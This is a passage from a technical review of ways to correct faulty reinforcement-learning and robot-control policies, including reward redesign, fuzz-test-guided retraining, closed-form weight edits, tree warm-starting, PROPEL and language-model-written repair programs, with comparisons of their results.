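Retraining suits this fault because the agent never learned the long sequence of actions that leads to the top. With a suitable reward, training can find that sequence without anyone writing it out.

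The new reward can be wrong too. For the game Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues wanted to reward progress towards the next pair of flags. Their printed formula adds the current distance to each flag and subtracts the previous one, which would reward moving away unless the distances are signed. They probably used a correct version in training, because the agent reached human scores, while agents without the extra reward did worse than random play.

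### Teaching the network from successful runs

Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, repaired networks without distilling them or reading any code. For Super Mario Bros., their method works as follows:

1. A search program looks for one run that completes the level, and backs up whenever Mario loses a life. The places it backs up to are dangerous but survivable, so they become test cases.
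2. A genetic algorithm changes and recombines sequences of actions to collect a variety of other successful runs.
3. The trained agent starts from each dangerous place and has to survive the next stretch. One action in a hundred is random, to test whether the agent has some margin for error.
4. Where the agent fails, the method collects the parts of successful runs that pass nearby. It trains the network further on a mixture of these examples and the agent's own experience. The share of examples rises gradually from zero to half, so that the training data doesn't change abruptly.
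5. The tests run again. If there are new failures, another repair round covers both the old and the new ones.

Tappler and colleagues compared this with training for longer. Both versions started from the same agent, which had already trained for 15,000 episodes. One had two repair rounds of 5,000 episodes each, plus 5,000 simulated episodes to collect successful runs, while the other had 15,000 more episodes of ordinary training. The researchers repeated each five times on two levels.

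On Level 3, longer training improved neither safety nor reward. The first repair round brought test failures close to zero, but the reward stayed low because the agent failed at a point the tests did not cover. The researchers added examples from around that point, and the second round raised the reward while keeping failures low.

On Level 4, the first round of repair corrected most of the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere and made the agent less safe overall. After the second round, only one test case still failed, in three of the five runs. New failures are the main risk of this kind of repair because further training can alter a network's action in any state, whereas a leaf edit changes actions only in its own region.

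The third experiment used a grid of rooms with lava, in which the agent has to reach a goal. According to the text, the share of failed tests fell from 0.16 to 0.0062, a reduction of 96%. But the chart's scale ends at 0.03, so the first number may be a misprint for 0.016, which would make the reduction about 61%. Longer training did not reduce the failures here either.

The method needs a simulator, a way to recognise failures, and a search that can find successful runs, but not an explanation of the fault. However, it doesn't prove that the controller is safe. The Level 3 agent did well in its tests but still failed just outside them.

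### Calculating a change to the weights

In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) corrected a much larger network without further training. The network, π0.5, has about 3.35 billion weights and controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In simulation, when told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", it usually picked up the cube but dropped it before reaching the bowl.

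To find the cause, Abbas and Seraj took the images from 21 recorded moments when the robot let go too early and gave them to the network again with different instructions. Renaming the cube changed nothing. When they put "in the bowl" directly after the cube as well, the network let go in only one to three of the 21 cases. It had apparently connected "in the bowl" only with the banana, though it could do the task when the instruction was clearer.

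They then changed the weights so that the original instruction would have the internal effect of the clearer one. The network processes its inputs in layers, and each layer multiplies lists of numbers by tables of weights. For one such table in each of 17 layers, the calculation has three steps:

1. Run the network with the original instruction and record the numbers that enter the table at 72 positions, averaged over six of the early releases. These form the rows of a matrix K.
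2. Run it with the clearer instruction and record how much the layer's contribution changes at each position. These differences form the rows of a matrix V.
3. Find a small change ΔW to the table that turns each row of K into approximately the matching row of V.

The third step has an exact formula:

ΔW = Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + λI)⁻¹ V

Here Kᵀ is K with rows and columns exchanged, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that limits the size of the change. Researchers call this a *closed-form* edit because the formula gives the answer directly.

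Suppose, as a made-up example with one position, that the recorded input is (3, 4) and the output should rise by 2. If λ is small enough to ignore, the formula changes the two weights by 0.24 and 0.32, which gives 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2. The output for the similar input (3, 3) also rises, by 1.68, although no change was requested there. The output for (4, −3) doesn't change. This edit affects other inputs in proportion to how closely they resemble the recorded ones, whereas an edit to a tree applies only within a region with exact borders.

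### What the weight edit did

Abbas and Seraj tested the edited and unedited networks from 128 starting situations that they had not used to develop the edit. The edit raised the number of successful runs from 27 to 106, fixing 81 that had failed and breaking two that had succeeded.

When the researchers reran a network with the same weights and starting situations, about a third of the outcomes changed by chance. But chance produces both improvements and losses, so it can't explain 81 improvements against two losses. Changing the network by the same amount in random directions didn't help. That version succeeded 9 times in 64, compared with 13 for the unedited network.

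They also tried the edit on 15 other tasks, and nobody had predicted the pattern of results. The edit raised success from 22 to 44 of 64 for picking up a pair of eyeglasses, and from 8 to 36 of 64 for putting a cube to the left of a bowl. It did not help with putting the cube to the right, where the robot never succeeded.

Abbas and Seraj detected no harm on the remaining 13 tasks, but their tests were too small to rule it out. Each task had 16 or 32 pairs of runs, and even 32 pairs could reliably detect only changes of about 27 percentage points or more. On four of these tasks, the unedited network never succeeded, so editing could not lower its score.

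The experiment shows that a precise correction doesn't always require readable code. The behaviour changed in a targeted way, but the edit altered 13.4% of the stored weights, or about 450 million numbers. A smaller version takes only 5.3 million numbers to store but still changes 7.4% of the weights when applied. Reviewers can't read such an edit the way they would a changed line in the Pong program, so they have to rely on tests.

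Giving the robot the clearer instruction is a simpler remedy for this fault. On 64 of the starting situations, this succeeded 57 times, compared with 50 for the edited network, a difference that could be due to chance. The edit is useful mainly when nobody can change the instruction.

### When there is nothing to copy

The weight edit worked because the network already had the skill and used it when the instruction was clearer. Edits for other kinds of fault failed. In one task, the robot had to pick up a flat box whose long side was wider than its gripper. Ten edits changed how the robot moved, but it never succeeded.

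In another task, the robot had to stack three cubes and often closed its empty gripper above the first two. An edit reduced these mistaken grasps from 73 to 5 on the 32 development runs. But on 64 new starting situations, successes only rose from 35 to 39 because the robot still couldn't place the third cube precisely. That increase could be due to chance.

The language model Claude Opus wrote these edits and the successful one for the cube and banana. In one experiment, the model tried to repair seven tasks, each in a separate session without access to the others' work. Only the cube and banana session produced a clear improvement, from 11 to 27 of 64. In that session, the model found the wording problem by itself but wrote a different edit.

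Abbas and Seraj conclude that one should edit a network if it already does the right thing for at least one input, and train it otherwise. This distinction is also useful for programs. The Seaquest program could already go up and needed only a rule for when to do so, whereas the Kangaroo program had no way to reach the top.

### Starting the training from a person's rules

People can also combine editing with training. In *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, Silva and Gombolay have a person write a decision tree, then use reinforcement learning to improve it. Their method makes each test in the tree soft, much like the tests Paleja and colleagues used in Overcooked.

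Suppose a controller must balance a pole on a cart, and the person's rule is to move left when the cart is right of centre and otherwise to move right. With the cart 2 units to the right, the soft test gives 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, so before training the controller moves left with a probability of 88%. Training can adjust the threshold, the actions and the weight given to each input. It can also add tests where a leaf doesn't clearly favour one action.

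Fifteen people, mostly computer science students, wrote rules for two simulated drones that follow wildfires. They chose the tests and actions from a list. The reward is the negative distance between the drones and the fires, so a number closer to zero is better:

| Starting rules | Median reward before training | Median reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Written by participants | −23 | −7.9 |
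| Random | −87 | −52 |

The participants' rules were better before training than the random rules were after it, and training improved the participants' rules further. The paper's abstract reports gains over the baseline of more than 80% before training and more than 60% after it. These percentages don't match the gains calculated from the medians, which are about 74% before training and 85% after.

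The benefit was even clearer in the strategy game StarCraft II, where one of the researchers wrote the rules. The initial controller won between 10.7% and 14% of games against the built-in opponent. After training, it won every game at the two easiest settings, 82.2% at medium difficulty and 26% at the hard setting. The other learning methods won no games, though two of them used the same rules in a different way.

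An edited program could serve as the starting point in the same way, but this kind of training does not protect the edit. Further training with the original Seaquest reward could weaken the guard, because ignoring the divers leaves more time for shooting. Anyone who trains further after an edit therefore has to correct the reward as well or keep the edited rule fixed.

### Adding a network to a program and fitting it again

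Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, use a network to improve a program but end with a program again. Their method, PROPEL, repeats two steps:

1. Keep the program π fixed and train a network f that adds a correction to its output. The combined controller is h(s) = π(s) + λf(s), where λ limits the size of the correction. This works when actions are numbers, such as a steering angle.
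2. Use h as the oracle and distil it into a new program with a DAgger-style loop. This program replaces π in the next round.

Verma and colleagues tested it on five tracks in a car-racing simulator, with 25 runs per track. The table gives the median lap time and the share of runs that crashed:

| Track | Starting controller | VIPER tree | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 s, 0% | 84 s, 24% | 78 s, 4% |
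| E-Road | 323 s, 0% | 88 s, 28% | 79 s, 4% |
| Aalborg | 244 s, 0% | 111 s, 40% | 110 s, 16% |
| Ruudskogen | 340 s, 0% | no median, 68% | 119 s, 24% |
| Alpine-2 | 403 s, 0% | no median, 92% | 236 s, 36% |

PROPEL's trees were faster and safer than the trees VIPER distilled once from a finished network, though on the last two tracks the network VIPER copied itself crashed in most runs. The simple controller that PROPEL started from never crashed, so PROPEL increased its speed but also introduced crashes.

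Verma and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the programs fall short of the best possible program. On average over T rounds, the shortfall is of the order

σ√(1/T + ε) + β

where σ measures the noise in the training updates, β their systematic error, and ε the error from fitting the program. More rounds reduce 1/T but not ε. The proof assumes a convex cost, and it concerns average performance, so it doesn't promise that any particular rule will survive. A finished program can still go through a formal check. The researchers used Z3 to prove that one of their programs responds smoothly to changes in its inputs, which took half a second.

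### Using repaired code to teach a network

*Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses code to improve a network, the reverse of distillation. The network, π0, controls a robot from images and instructions. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, examines π0's failed runs to find when each one started to go wrong. It then writes a program that takes over from that point and completes the task, revising the program until it works. The successful runs become training examples for π0, which afterwards works without the program.

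In simulation, the researchers compared this with further training on only the network's own successful runs:

| Set of tasks | Before | Trained on its own successes | Trained with repair programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 79.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| MetaWorld-10 | 80.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Three RoboCasa tasks | 0% | not possible | 30.0% |

In the RoboCasa tasks, the network had no successes to learn from, but the language model could write programs that succeeded. This gives the method an advantage over the weight edit, which needs an input that already works.

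Even when a repair program succeeds at a task, its runs can be poor training data for a network. In a separate test on LIBERO, a network trained on the programs' unprocessed runs never succeeded. The runs were so smooth and alike that they probably included too few examples of recovering from small errors, as with the laps of human driving in Super Tux Kart. When the researchers added small random disturbances to the programs' movements, the success rate rose to 81%. It reached 89% after they removed frames in which hardly anything moved, and 95% after they also discarded runs that differed too much from the original network's predictions.

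Training removed some failures and barely affected others. In a task with two coffee pots, the gripper was misaligned with a handle in 22% of runs before training and in none of the test runs afterward. Trouble approaching the second pot only fell from 10% to 8%. The only way to find out what the network had learned was to run it again, whereas an editor could check a program directly for the new rule.

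### Why a fresh distillation can erase an edit

A team may want both a network that keeps learning and a program that people can correct. Whenever the network changes, the team has to distil it again, and the new program may not include earlier edits.

If someone edited only the old program, the oracle still outputs the old action, so the fitting algorithm treats the edit as an error. The new program may also use different tests and thresholds, so there may be no matching line to paste the edit into.

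Adding corrected examples to the data may not be enough. Suppose there are 10,000 states and the edit matters in only 50 of them. A program that ignores the edit disagrees with the corrected data in just 0.5% of states. If the program has room for only one more test, and a different test would remove 100 other disagreements, the algorithm will choose that one. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

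PROPEL offers some protection because the current program is part of the next oracle, so an edit to the program carries over into the combined controller. But the network can learn to cancel the edit if it reduces the reward, and the next program fitted to the oracle can still leave it out. Verma and colleagues often keep the recorded states from earlier rounds, but they relabel them with the latest combined controller's actions, so saving the states alone doesn't preserve the corrected actions.

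There are several ways to make an edit last, depending on its kind:

- **Put a guard back after every distillation.** This is easy because a guard doesn't depend on the lines below it.
- **Remove a misleading input before fitting.** Without `Enemy.y` among its inputs, the new Pong program can't test it.
- **Save tests with the required result.** A test can be a single state with the right action, but a whole run in a modified game such as LazyEnemy covers more. If the new program fails, the team can reject it or repair it.
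- **Make the edit a constraint.** A solver can require the right action in listed states, as in the repairs that change leaf scores as little as possible, and a formal rule can cover a whole region.

A constraint prevents a new program from dropping an edit, while saved tests only detect the loss afterwards. But constraints can conflict with one another or preserve a rule that no longer makes sense after the network has improved, so someone has to review them periodically. None of the studies in this section measures how often edits survive a new distillation.

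### Which methods researchers have compared

The table sets the alternatives beside an edit to a distilled program:

| Method | Main cost | What can change | Best available assurance | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a distilled program | Making the copy and finding the rule | Actions in the edited region | Formal proof, if the program and the model of the environment allow it | The controller may reach states where its old rules fail |
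| New inputs or rewards (Delfosse and colleagues) | A full training run | Any action | The controller can't use a removed input | Loss of legitimate uses of that input |
| Learning from successful runs (Tappler and colleagues) | A search, then 5,000 episodes per round | Any action | Tests in dangerous states | New failures after the first round on one level |
| Weight edit (Abbas and Seraj) | Recorded failures and an instruction that works | Any action, mostly for similar inputs | Tests on paired runs | Gains on two other tasks, and no harm detected in small tests |
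| Training from a person's tree (Silva and Gombolay) | Writing the tree, then training | Any action | Tests | Training may override the person's rules |
| PROPEL (Verma and colleagues) | Repeated training and distillation | The whole program | Formal proof for the finished program | Crashes that the starting controller did not have |
| Repair programs as teachers (Teng and colleagues) | A language model, a simulator and further training | Any action | Tests | Some failures barely improved |

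A few studies compared these methods directly with an alternative. Tappler and colleagues compared their repairs with longer training of the same agent. Abbas and Seraj compared their weight edit with a clearer instruction and with a random change, and Teng and colleagues compared two sources of training examples. Within each study, the options compared started from the same network and the same failures.

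The closest thing to such a test for program edits compared editing with five minutes of retraining in Overcooked. Both groups started with the same controller, but they were trying to raise the score rather than remove a particular fault.

The Pong shortcut is the only fault that researchers have corrected both by editing a program and by retraining, but they did so in separate papers with different agents. Kohler and colleagues tested the edited program in LazyEnemy, while Delfosse and colleagues describe how the retrained agent played in NoEnemy. The results therefore don't show which correction worked better.

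No study here compares a program edit with a weight edit, learning from successful runs, or training on examples from repair programs. Pong would be a practical place to start, because the fault is well known and the modified games already exist. A weight edit there might copy the network's internal response to the same ball when the opponent's paddle is level with it. Researchers could apply each method to one network and its distilled program, then compare the scores in all three versions of the game, the working time, and the number of other states in which the action changed.
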